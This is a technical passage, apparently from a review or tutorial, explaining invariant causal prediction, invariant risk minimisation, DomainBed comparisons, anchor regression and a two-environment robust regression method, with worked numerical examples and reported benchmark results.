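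They also propose a weaker requirement that allows for confounding. The distribution of Y − Xγ must be the same in every environment, but it no longer has to be independent of the predictors. The earlier family of worlds shows how this works. There, Y = aX + (1 − a)Z + noise, where Z is hidden. X equals Z in the first environment and Z + w in the second, where w is independent noise of variance 1. For any candidate coefficient γ,

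variance of Y − γX in the first environment = (1 − γ)² + 1

variance of Y − γX in the second environment = (1 − γ)² + (a − γ)² + 1

The two are equal only if γ = a, so comparing them identifies the causal coefficient however strong the confounding is. The original test would fail here. For example, at a = 0.5, the regression slope changes from 1 to 0.75 and the variance of Y changes from 2 to 2.25, so the test rejects both {X} and the empty set. The procedure then returns nothing, even though X is a cause of Y.

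The weaker requirement takes more computation to test. Under the original requirement, an ordinary regression gives the only coefficients worth testing for each set of predictors. Under the weaker one, the analyst may have to search a grid of values for γ whose size grows exponentially with the number of predictors. Faster methods exist, but they restrict how the environments may differ.

### Empty outputs

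The most common complaint about invariant causal prediction is that it identifies too few causes. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, write that the output easily collapses to the empty set when there are too few interventions. In simulations by Peters and colleagues across 100 settings, their procedure kept the chance of reporting a false cause at or below about 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while LiNGAM, which relies on non-normal noise, was best in 54.

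Part of the problem is the faster test. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which it accepts a set it should reject, even with unlimited data. Let Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = X₁ + U, where the variances of X₁ and U are 1 and 4 in one environment and 4 and 1 in the other. The regression slope of Y on X₂ is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so {X₂} is not invariant. But the pooled slope is 0.5, and the residuals from it have the same distribution in both environments. The test therefore accepts both {X₁} and {X₂}, so their intersection, the output, is empty. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the coefficients directly, which finds more causes in their simulations while still controlling errors.

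The rest of the problem is that the procedure returns only predictors it can name individually with high confidence, although the accepted sets contain more information. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (Li and Goeman, 2024) uses this information by counting how many members of any given group of predictors each accepted set contains. The smallest count is a lower bound on the number of true causes in the group. The bounds hold for all groups at once if S* is one of the accepted sets, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. In the example where X₂ stood in for X₃, every accepted set contains X₂ or X₃, so the analyst can conclude that at least one of them is a direct cause, although the original procedure returns neither.

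In one of Li and Goeman's simulations, eight of ten predictors were true causes, and each of the eleven environments had 50 rows. The original procedure identified 1.37 causes on average at α = 0.05, while the new bound for all ten predictors together averaged 3.24. The new method uses the same tests and keeps every original discovery. They also develop a version that limits the expected share of false discoveries instead of the chance of making any. It often finds more causes, but with weak interventions and a strict level it can find fewer.

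Someone who only wants stable predictions can skip the intersection. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes using whichever accepted set predicts best. When only the laboratories differ, the accepted sets are ∅ and {X₁}, with errors of 2 and 1, so this rule keeps the dose. This choice does not imply that the dose is a cause, and the rule protects only against the kinds of change that the environments contain.

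### The number of sets to test

With p predictors there are 2ᵖ sets, which is 1,024 for ten predictors, about a billion for thirty, and a number with more than 1,800 digits for all 6,170 yeast genes. *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) found that running time roughly doubled with each added variable. A greedy search, which changes the set step by step and never revisits earlier changes, ran much faster but recovered the true causes less reliably as the number of variables grew.

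Peters and colleagues suggest ways to shorten the search. If the empty set passes, the output must be empty and the search can stop. One can also limit the size of the sets, or screen the predictors first, as in the yeast study. If screening keeps all true causes with probability at least 1 − α, the guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. If it drops a true cause, that cause becomes a hidden variable.

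Gu and colleagues prove that finding invariant sets of predictors is NP-hard in a linear model with two environments, even when the analyst knows all variances and covariances exactly and only has to decide whether any set has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. They translate a standard logic puzzle, whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given formula, into a pair of environments that has such a set exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of predictors.

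The difficulty remains even when the environments vary enough to identify the answer, and even under the stricter form of invariance that Peters and colleagues use. Looking for invariance is harder than looking for a short list of good predictors, because lasso may not find the best list but still predicts reasonably well with little computation. Gu and colleagues show that invariance has no comparable general-purpose fallback.

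This result concerns the worst case, and practical problems may be easier. Gu and colleagues propose an estimator that adds a penalty to pooled least squares. The penalty on each coefficient depends on how much predictions shift between environments when that predictor is added to a small set of others. A weak penalty gives the best pooled predictor and, under additional assumptions about the system, a strong one gives the causal model.

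Zhang and colleagues instead give each set of predictors a score that adds up the squared differences in coefficients and in residual variance between environments. For the two hospitals, with equal weights, the score is 0 for {X₁}, 1.08 for both predictors, 4.11 for {X₂} and 9 for the empty set. An optimisation program then searches for the lowest score, discarding whole families of sets once it proves that none of them beats the best set so far. It can still take exponential time, but if it stops early it reports how far its answer could be from the best. They use leave-one-environment-out cross-validation to set the tuning parameters of their prediction method.

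### When the target's own mechanism changes

All of this assumes that the relation between Y and its direct causes stays the same. In the yeast data, the researchers knew which strains lacked the target gene and could leave them out. Often nobody knows whether the relation has changed. A new treatment might make infections milder at hospital B, or the noise in Y might grow. In the more extreme system from Arjovsky and colleagues, the variance of the noise e doubles between environments, and all four sets fail the full test, although the coefficient of X₁ stays at 1 when X₁ is the only predictor.

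If such changes affect only a few environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting any set that is invariant in all but a fixed number of them. This approach does not help predict outcomes in a new environment where the mechanism has changed again.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, address this case for targets that fall into classes. They rely on an effect of Y whose own mechanism has not changed. Suppose that among patients with a given exposure, a marker averages 10 in those who are infected and 2 in those who are not, and that this holds in every hospital. A new hospital has measured the marker but has not diagnosed anyone. If its patients with that exposure average 4, the share p who are infected must satisfy

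10p + 2(1 − p) = 4,

so p is 25%. The infection rate may have changed for any reason at all, and the calculation still works. The averages 10 and 2 come from the labelled data of the old hospitals, and the 4 comes from the unlabelled data of the new one. Goddard and Xiang call this partial invariance, because one part of the prediction rule stays fixed while the other part adapts.

The method now relies mainly on the marker, which invariant causal prediction discards. The new hospital's laboratory must produce readings in the same way as the old ones, and the marker's average must differ between the classes. The analyst must also account for the marker's other direct causes. A hidden cause of Y does no harm unless it also affects the marker. With more than two classes, the method needs either an assumed formula for the class probabilities or several effects of Y like the marker, one fewer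 than the number of classes.

In simulations with two classes and one usable effect, the method was right about 95% of the time, compared with about 45% for a neural network and about 50% for stabilised regression, a relative of invariant causal prediction. The simulated change was severe, because Y's causes always had a positive influence in the training environments and a negative influence in the new one.

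Goddard and Xiang also tested the method in a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which researchers control lamps and filters and record sensor readings. The task was to classify the brightness of a green light as low, medium or high, and each environment restricted the brightness to a different range. The neural-network version of the method beat all its rivals whichever environment served as the new one. But none of the rivals used the unlabelled data from that environment, so part of the advantage may come from having more information. The search for suitable predictors and effects also still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

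## Coloured digits and invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction starts from a list of candidate predictors, such as genes. The pixels of an image can't serve as such a list, because no single pixel makes a photograph a picture of a cow, and the same pixel can show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next. There are also too many sets of pixels to test, as there were with the yeast genes.

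Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, in which a neural network learns the predictors together with the rule that uses them. In their motivating example, most cows are photographed in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can do well on these photographs by recognising the landscape, and then fail on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that the background is not what makes the animal a cow.

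### The coloured-digit task

Invariant Risk Minimization tests its method on a small version of this problem, built from the MNIST handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but each label is then flipped with probability 25%. Images whose final label is 1 are coloured red and the others green, except that 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment get the wrong colour.

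Someone who reads the digits perfectly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in both training and test, because a quarter of the labels are flipped. Predicting from colour alone works better than this in training but does very badly in the test.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Random folds in the pool | Leave one environment out | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
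| shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% | 10% |

Using both shape and colour gives no better accuracy on the pooled training data than using colour alone. When the two disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule always follows colour.

Ordinary cross-validation therefore favours colour over shape by ten percentage points. Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation favours it by the same margin, because colour is correlated with the label in the same direction in both training environments. The only evidence against colour is that its accuracy differs between the two environments, at 80% and 90%, while that of shape stays at 75%, and neither score reflects this difference.

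Without the label flips, shape would always predict the label correctly, and a network trained in the ordinary way would gain much less from using colour.

### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the image into a few numbers, and a classifier w turns those numbers into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

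minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. If Φ keeps only the colour, the best classifier gives a red image an 80% chance of label 1 in the first environment and a 90% chance in the second. No single classifier is best in both, so the constraints rule out colour. If Φ keeps only the shape, the best probabilities are the same in both environments, so the constraints can be met.

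Neural networks cannot easily solve such a problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. The whole network becomes Φ, and w shrinks to a single number that multiplies its output and stays fixed at 1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The penalty λ here applies to variation between environments, rather than to large coefficients as in ridge regression. A slope of zero means that scaling the output up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. A network that relies on colour and assigns 85% probability to its answers is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so the penalty is positive in both.

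The two hospitals show the calculation. For squared error, the slope is zero when the prediction f satisfies E[f²] = E[Yf]. With f = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, where X₁ is the dose and X₂ the blood marker, this gives

hospital A: b₁² + 2b₁b₂ + 2.25b₂² = b₁ + 2b₂

hospital B: 4b₁² + 8b₁b₂ + 9b₂² = 4b₁ + 5b₂

Subtracting the second line from four times the first leaves 0 = 3b₂, so the marker's coefficient must be zero and b₁ must be either 0 or 1. Since b₁ = 0 predicts worse, with a large λ the method uses the dose alone. It also finds the dose in the more extreme system, where the noise in Y doubles between environments and invariant causal prediction rejects every set, because it requires the best prediction, but not the size of the errors, to stay the same.

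Arjovsky and colleagues reported these average accuracies over ten runs on the coloured digits. Plain training means minimising the average loss on the pooled data.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The new method came within about six points of a network that never had access to colour, but it lost more than 16 points in the training environments. An analyst who chose λ by ordinary cross-validation would avoid that loss by setting λ close to zero, which would bring back the colour rule.

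### How many environments it takes

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in linear systems, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, provided the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The number of environments required by the theorem can grow with the number of features, although two were enough for the coloured digits.

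In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) made the condition exact for a simple classification model. Some features in the model relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the averages of other features change between environments. The network receives a mixture of all of them. With a linear mixture and unlimited data, the objective leads to the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than unstable features.

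Suppose the animal photographs have two unstable features, grass and sunlight, each with variance 1. In the first environment, grass averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels, and sunlight averages 1 and −1. In the second environment the averages are swapped, so grass averages 1 and −1 and sunlight averages 3 and −3. Each feature changes, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both environments. A classifier that uses the sum satisfies the constraint and predicts better than one that doesn't use it. A third environment, where both features average 3 for cows, would show that the sum is also unstable, because it would average 6 there.

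Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when there are too few environments, a predictor can satisfy the constraint using unstable features alone. If those features are informative enough, the predictor also has lower training error than the best invariant predictor. Photographs probably have far more than two unstable features, and most image collections have only a few environments.

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), including three of the original method's four inventors, tested the practical method on six small problems. Each problem had five stable features, five unstable ones and three environments. They compared the method with a reference model trained on data with the unstable features scrambled. The method came close to the reference model only on a regression task much like the hospital example and on a version of that task with the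 features mixed together. On a cow-and-camel problem, it was wrong 42% to 50% of the time, while the reference model made no errors. On another problem, it approached the best possible result once there were about six environments, one more than the number of unstable features. They chose all settings by ordinary pooled validation, which may have held the method back.

Having more environments than unstable predictors is not always enough for invariant risk minimisation to find the right predictor. Huh and Baidya's *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) analysed a regression with one stable feature, one unstable feature and two environments. The practical penalty was zero for both the right predictor and a wrong one with a lower training error.

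The same flaw appears in a variant of the hospital example. If hospital B has a better laboratory, with var(u) = 1, and more varied doses, with var(X₁) = 10, then coefficients of about (0.08, 0.86) make both slopes zero. Their errors are 0.21 in A and 0.80 in B, compared with 1 in each for the dose alone. If the variables are normal, the original two-level objective accepts these coefficients too. Yet the best coefficients for the two predictors differ between the hospitals, so the relation is not invariant. In a third hospital with A's doses and var(u) = 10, the error would be about 7.4. Invariant causal prediction would detect the difference between 0.21 and 0.80, which invariant risk minimisation ignores by design. The condition of Rosenfeld and colleagues does not protect against this case because it assumes that the stable features keep the same distribution, and the distribution of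 doses differs between A and B.

Huh and Baidya proposed reversing the requirement, so that the network's average output for images with the same label is the same in every environment. In the coloured digits, this rules out colour but not shape. However, Arjovsky and colleagues had already pointed out that methods that match features within each label go wrong if the mix of digits changes, for example because one environment has more sevens.

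### A predictor that only looks invariant

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a more worrying result. They constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training environments, but everywhere else uses all features, exactly as a predictor from plain training would.

Hardly any training examples fall outside the first region. With 100 unstable features and one natural choice of the region's size, at most about four in a million do. The penalty is therefore almost zero, and an analyst would need an enormous sample to notice anything wrong. But in a new environment far enough from the old ones, nearly all examples fall outside the region, where the predictor relies on the unstable features. If their relation to the label has reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than about 97% of the time.

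The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but it does not show that training a network would find it. Even so, a low penalty in training does not guarantee that a non-linear predictor will work in environments far from the training ones. One remedy is to collect data from environments that cover the whole range of possible changes, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that training without the penalty could then be expected to do just as well.

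### Choosing the settings without the test environment

Every one of these methods has settings such as λ, and somebody has to choose them before the new environment arrives. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete. They built a test bed called DomainBed to compare 14 training methods on seven image collections, with three rules for choosing the settings:

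- the best accuracy on held-out images pooled from all training environments;
- the best average accuracy in leave-one-environment-out cross-validation;
- the best accuracy on held-out images from the test environment, which nobody could use in practice.

Each environment served as the test environment in turn. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment and repeated the study three times, training about 58,000 models in total. On the coloured digits, the results depended heavily on the rule for choosing the settings.

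| Rule for choosing the settings | Plain training, tested where colour is right 90% of the time | Plain training, tested where colour is right 10% of the time | Invariant risk minimisation, tested where colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 71.7% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Leave one environment out | 50.0% | 10.0% | 23.1% |
| Validation on the test environment | 71.8% | 28.7% | 58.5% |

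In the last column, invariant risk minimisation produced models that were right more than half the time in the reversed environment, but pooled validation did not select them. Leave-one-environment-out validation did slightly better, but its figure has a standard error of 10.7 points, which is consistent with two runs near 10% and one much higher.

Leaving out an environment works badly here because there are only two training environments. The method then trains on a single environment, with no other to compare it to, and can rely on colour. The resulting score is weak evidence of how the same λ would perform with both environments.

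The 50% in the first column probably has a different cause. In the two training environments there, colour predicts the label correctly 80% and 10% of the time. A network trained on one of them learns to use colour in a way that is mostly wrong in the other, where it classifies only 10% or 20% of the images correctly. A network that has learned nothing gets 50%, so leave-one-environment-out tends to select settings under which the network hardly learns.

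The differences between methods were small when averaged over all seven collections and all test environments. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across environments.

| Rule for choosing the settings | Plain training | Invariant risk minimisation | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| Leave one environment out | 63.2% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Validation on the test environment | 68.7% | 66.9% | 69.2% |

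Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over plain training by any method. They concluded that no method beat it by more than one point, although CORAL was 1.8 points ahead in their own results when they left out one environment at a time. Replacing a small network with a larger one raised the accuracy of plain training by 3.7 points on the five collections where they tried it, more than any change of method in the table.

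This result is not a general argument for pooled validation. Pooled validation beat leave-one-environment-out validation by 3.4 points for plain training, but about 2.1 of those points come from the coloured digits alone, where leave-one-environment-out validation picked networks that had barely learned. Validation on the test environment gave better results, which suggests that better models were available.

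The choice of image collections also favours plain training. In an earlier version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that the coloured digits are the only one of the seven collections in which the environment changes the relation between image and label. In the others the relation stays the same, so that a dog, for example, is labelled a dog in both photographs and cartoons. Arjovsky and colleagues had already argued that when people label images by looking at them, this relation is often stable and plain training has a good chance of working. They expected invariance to help more when the label comes from another source, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

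*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) describes the same contrast between good results on toy problems and disappointing results on realistic ones, and distinguishes four possible sources of error. The model may fit even its training data poorly, its features may fail to separate the classes in the new environment, the features of old and new images may not align, or the best classifier for those features may change between environments.

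### Larger shifts in the training data

More recently, Zheng and Teng (2026) attributed the success of plain training to the data rather than the method. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, they argue that plain training comes close to an invariant predictor when the training environments differ enough from one another.

In one experiment, networks were trained on coloured digits from two environments, with the wrong colour in 10% of the images in the first and 20% in the second. The second environment's share was then raised to 50%, while the test environment's stayed at 90%.

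| Method | Test accuracy, 10% and 20% wrong in training | Test accuracy, 10% and 50% wrong in training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Plain training on grey images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The improvement for plain training is large, but 49.5% is still no better than chance. A second check, which swapped the colours of the test images, gives better evidence. The swap changed the accuracy of plain training in the reversed environment by 56.5 points with the smaller shift and by 27.2 points with the larger one, so the network trained with the larger shift still used colour, but less.

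Simple arithmetic explains much of this. With colour wrong in 10% and 50% of the images, it is right in 70% of the pooled images. A network that read the digits perfectly would be right 75% of the time, so it would now do better by ignoring colour. The networks in this experiment reached only about 65% on grey images, so using colour still helped them.

The same arithmetic suggests that plain training improves when the unstable predictor becomes less useful on average, and that a larger shift between environments is only one way to bring this about. Two environments with 30% wrong colours each do not differ, yet colour is again right in 70% of the pool. Environments with 0% and 40% wrong colours differ by as much as those with 10% and 50%, but colour is right in 80% of the pool and still beats shape.

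Zheng and Teng's regression example has the same ambiguity. Plain training gets closer to the true coefficients with thirty environments than with three, but the effect of Y is also much noisier in the larger collection. In the hospital example, training on two identical hospitals with var(u) = 30 would give the marker a weight of only 0.03.

Zheng and Teng also offer theorems that link larger shifts to smaller errors. The theorems require at least three environments, and more as the shift grows, so they do not cover the experiment with two. The bounds are also stated for any estimator, apparently even one that ignores the data, so the experiments are better evidence. Zheng and Teng acknowledge that they used only synthetic data and that analysts usually do not know how large the shift in their data is.

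Their results also give a reason to use methods that take the environments into account. Invariant risk minimisation beat plain training by about eight points when the environments differed strongly, though it did worse when they differed little. A second version of the method reached 42.8% in the latter case, but it had also learned little from the training environments, scoring below 60% on them.

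### Telling the model about its environment

Plain training uses only the pooled images, and pooling can hide that colour is an unstable predictor. Environments with 10% and 20% wrong colours produce the same pool as two environments with 15% each. An analyst can tell that colour is unstable in the first case only from a record of which environment each image came from, although some methods try to reconstruct such a record.

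A model can also use information about the environment when it makes predictions. DomainBed includes adaptive risk minimisation, which gives the classifier a summary of the unlabelled images from the current environment. When tested in an environment where colour matches the label 90% of the time, it reached 82.0% accuracy, against 71.7% for plain training. No predictor that ignores colour can exceed 75% on this task.

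The likely explanation is that the network can tell from unlabelled images whether colour is positively or negatively correlated with the label. In an environment where colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, it agrees with the digit's shape in 70% of images, compared with 30% where colour is correct only 10% of the time. The training environments included one of each kind, so the network could learn to use colour differently depending on the summary. Goddard and Xiang's partial-invariance method similarly relies on unlabelled data from the new environment.

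In the original task, however, colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both training environments, so the network cannot learn from them that the correlation can reverse. Adaptive risk minimisation scored 10.2% on this task, no better than plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention that the standard form of the problem leaves out the times, places and other metadata that often come with real data and could show how environments are related.

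## Cross-validation with two environments in single-cell and light-tunnel data

The coloured-digits example left open how to choose the penalty on variation between environments without data from the new environment. For linear regression with two environments, the method of Berarducci and colleagues, mentioned in the two-hospitals example, offers a way to choose it.

### From least squares to the stationary point

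Write R_A(b) and R_B(b) for the expected squared error of coefficients b in environments A and B. Then

pooled risk: R₊(b) = R_A(b) + R_B(b)

risk difference: R_Δ(b) = R_B(b) − R_A(b)

Least squares with equal weight on each environment minimises the pooled risk. For the two hospitals, the risk difference is 3(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + 3.75b₂², which is lowest at the causal coefficients (1, 0).

The risk difference does not always have a lowest point. Suppose hospital B still had the more varied doses but hospital A had the poor laboratory. The second term would then be −3.75b₂², so putting more and more weight on the marker would lower the difference without limit while ruining the model's predictions in A. The surface would still have exactly one stationary point, meaning a point where it is flat. That point would be (1, 0), and the surface around it would be shaped like the middle of a saddle.

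Berarducci and colleagues therefore use a convexified risk difference, R_Δ⁺. To construct it, they subtract one environment's matrix of predictor second moments (mean squares and mean products) from the other's and replace each negative eigenvalue of the result with its absolute value. R_Δ⁺ is zero at the stationary point, and it curves up in the directions where R_Δ curves down, by the same amount. For the original two hospitals, the matrix difference has no negative eigenvalues, so R_Δ⁺ equals R_Δ.

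Their estimator minimises

½ R₊(b) + (γ/2) R_Δ⁺(b)

Here γ is the weight of the penalty, not a coefficient as in invariant causal prediction. The solution has a closed formula, so there is no search through sets of predictors. For the hospitals it is

b₂ = 0.32 / (1 + 0.6γ), b₁ = 1 − b₂

| γ | Weight on the marker | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
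| 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.008 |
| limit | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The path starts at the pooled least-squares fit and ends at the stationary point of the risk difference. Along it, the average error rises and the gap between the hospitals closes.

### Why the penalty gives a worst-case guarantee

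The objective is also the largest error the model can have in a whole set of unseen environments. The prediction error Y − Xb is a linear combination of the target and the predictors, so its mean square depends only on their second moments. Let M₊ be the sum of the two environments' second-moment matrices, now including Y, and M_Δ⁺ the matrix that belongs to the convexified difference. Take a reference distribution with second moments

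½ M₊ + (γ/2) M_Δ⁺

and consider every environment in which no linear combination of the variables has a larger mean square than in this reference. The model's error in such an environment cannot exceed its error in the reference distribution, which is exactly the objective. The reference distribution belongs to the set itself, so the bound is tight. The argument needs finite second moments but no causal graph, and the true relation between X and Y need not be linear.

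In the hospital example, the reference distribution is a third hospital extrapolated from the two observed ones, with var(u) = 2.125 + 1.875γ and var(X₁) = 2.5 + 1.5γ. The estimator is ordinary least squares for this third hospital, and γ sets how far to extrapolate. At γ = 1 the third hospital is hospital B, so the estimator gives B's least-squares coefficients, (0.8, 0.2). At γ = 3 it is as far beyond B as B is beyond A, with var(u) = 7.75 and var(X₁) = 7.

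### What the held-out rows measure

An analyst who knew the size of future shifts could set γ directly. Otherwise, Berarducci and colleagues recommend k-fold cross-validation with rows from both environments, scoring each γ by the average convexified risk difference on the held-out rows.

Held-out pooled error is the wrong criterion for choosing γ. The fit at γ = 0 minimises the pooled risk by definition, so any positive γ raises it, as the average errors in the table show. In a small sample, a positive γ might score best by chance or by making the estimates more stable, but with more rows the selected γ would approach zero.

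The new score requires a second distribution. The true difference between two random halves of hospital A's rows would be zero for every γ, so the held-out differences would reflect only chance.

In the two-worlds example, a second environment adds independent noise of variance 1 to X. The risk difference between the environments is then (b − a)², so a held-out estimate of it gives information about the causal coefficient a. In world 1 the fitted slope is 1 at every γ. In world 2 it is 2/(3 + γ), which falls from 0.67 at γ = 0 towards the causal value of 0 as γ grows.

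But this score also favours large γ. The true convexified difference is smallest in the limit of large γ, so with enough data cross-validation will choose the largest γ available, however mild the shifts the analyst expects. In two simulations by Berarducci and colleagues, it chose γ = 30, the largest value they tried. It tends to choose a smaller γ when the environments are similar or there are few rows, because the stationary point is then hard to estimate. This makes it useful against sampling noise, but it does not weigh the benefit of robustness against the loss of performance in ordinary conditions.

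### When the limit is causal

At the stationary point, the average product of each predictor with the residual Y − Xb is the same in both environments. Berarducci and colleagues prove that this point is the vector of causal coefficients *a* under three conditions:

- The mean of Y given its direct causes is the same linear function of them in every environment.
- The average product of each predictor with the causal residual Y − Xa is the same in every environment.
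- The environments differ enough, in every direction of the predictors, for the stationary point to be unique.

The proof uses the second condition to show that *a* is a stationary point and the third to show that there is no other. It does not use the first condition, which would exclude many hidden confounders. In the two-worlds example, the first condition fails whenever there is confounding, but the limit is still *a*.

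A shift in Y can break the second condition. In one simulation, Y = X₁ + H + noise, where H is a hidden confounder that also affects X₁, and X₂ = −Y + noise. The second environment adds random shifts to X₁, X₂ and Y, with means 2, 1 and 3. The causal coefficients are (1, 0), but cross-validation selected γ = 9.2 on a path whose coefficients tended to (0.44, −0.92). The model therefore relied mostly on X₂, which is an effect of Y.

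Those two numbers are estimates from a finite sample. With unlimited data they would converge to about (0.59, −0.90), which gives errors of 1.19 and 2.33 in the two environments. The causal coefficients give errors of 2 and 15. They do badly in the second environment because the shift in Y affects X₂ but not X₁. The non-causal model is therefore better for someone who expects more shifts of this kind.

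In this example, the worst-case guarantee also doesn't cover one of the environments the model was fitted to. At the limit, the convexified difference is zero, so the guaranteed maximum is the average of the two errors, 1.76, whatever γ is. The second environment's actual error is higher, at 2.33, so that environment must lie outside the protected set for every γ. The same happens whenever the two errors still differ at the stationary point, for example because the target is noisier in one environment.

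In another simulation, X₂ is an effect of Y in the first environment and a cause of Y in the second, so the environments do not share a causal graph. The method still returns a path, with γ = 1.9 selected and a limit of (1.27, −0.19), but there is no single causal model that these coefficients could match.

### Robust predictors and causal predictors

Even an analyst who knows the causal coefficients may not want to predict with them. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example with a hidden confounder H and a recorded outside influence A, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability:

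X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, while least squares gives 1.67. If a constant shift t replaces A in a new environment, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| Predictor | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
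| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient beats least squares only when the shift is larger than 2, and it beats the compromise in the middle row only when the shift is larger than about 3.5. If the shift acts on the hidden confounder instead of X, Rothenhäusler and colleagues find that the causal coefficient does worse than both at every shift size they plot.

Anchor regression, the method behind the compromise, requires a recorded variable that influences the system from outside, such as A here, or the date or laboratory. It splits the residuals into the part that this anchor predicts and the rest, and gives the squared anchor part a weight of γ. At γ = 1 this is least squares. Like the two-environment estimator, it minimises the worst-case error over a set of shifts that grows with γ. But if the anchor is only an environment label, the method compares only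 the average residuals. These averages are zero in both hospitals for any coefficients, so anchor regression would return the pooled fit at every γ.

In anchor regression, the analyst can use cross-validation to choose γ according to how much bad cases matter. Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather, with the day as the anchor. They held out whole days, as in leave-one-environment-out cross-validation, and scored each γ by a chosen quantile of the daily errors. For the 90% quantile, which reflects the bad days, the best γ was about 2, and the error was 10% lower than with least squares. The best γ for the 5% quantile was about 0.35. This procedure assumes that future days will vary much as past days did.

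*Causal Regularization* by Kania and Wit (2022), which shares its main title with Janzing's paper, is the direct forerunner of the two-environment method. Their version requires an undisturbed reference environment, a linear system and no intervention on Y. They also cross-validate the risk difference, and prove that with normal data the chosen penalty approaches the best one on this measure as the sample grows. In their simulations with 250 rows per environment, an intermediate penalty did much better than the end of the path, where estimates varied widely. When they predicted the activity of one yeast gene from ten others, the cross-validated model had a smaller error than the end of the path in each of 25 held-out groups of deletions, but they did not compare it with least squares.

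*Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) extends anchor regression to environments that differ in their variances as well as their means. Its method, DRIG, can use more than two environments and allows interventions on Y, but its guarantee assumes a linear system and a reference environment with the least variation. For the two hospitals, with equal weights, DRIG gives the same coefficients as the method of Berarducci and colleagues when its γ is set higher by 1.

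### Predicting gene activity in human cells

Berarducci and colleagues tested their predictions on data from RPE1 cells, a line of human retinal cells. Replogle and colleagues published the data in 2022, after measuring gene activity in single cells following interventions on many genes. The test used ten highly active genes, one as the target and nine as predictors. One training environment consisted of 11,485 control cells, and the other pooled 1,120 cells from interventions on four of the nine predictors. Another 417 interventions, none used in training, served as test environments.

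| | All training cells | 100 cells per environment |
|---|---|---|
| Selected γ | 1.93 | 0.28 |
| Test environments where least squares had the lower error | 314 (75%) | 95 (23%) |
| Test environments where the new method had the lower error | 103 (25%) | 322 (77%) |

With all the cells, least squares did better in three quarters of the test environments, mostly by small margins. Where the new method did better, the margin was sometimes larger. Berarducci and colleagues attribute this result to the many test environments that resemble the training data. By their approximate classification, 121 of the 417 fall within the set already protected at γ = 0, another 77 within the larger set at γ = 1.93, and 219 outside both. This can be only part of the explanation, because even if least squares did better in all 121, it must also have done better in at least 193 of the other 296.

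Counting wins is also a hard test for a method designed to limit the largest errors. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on the same cells by their worst-case error. DRIG combined with a further penalty had the lowest worst-case error in most settings, which suggests that differences between environments can be useful in these data.

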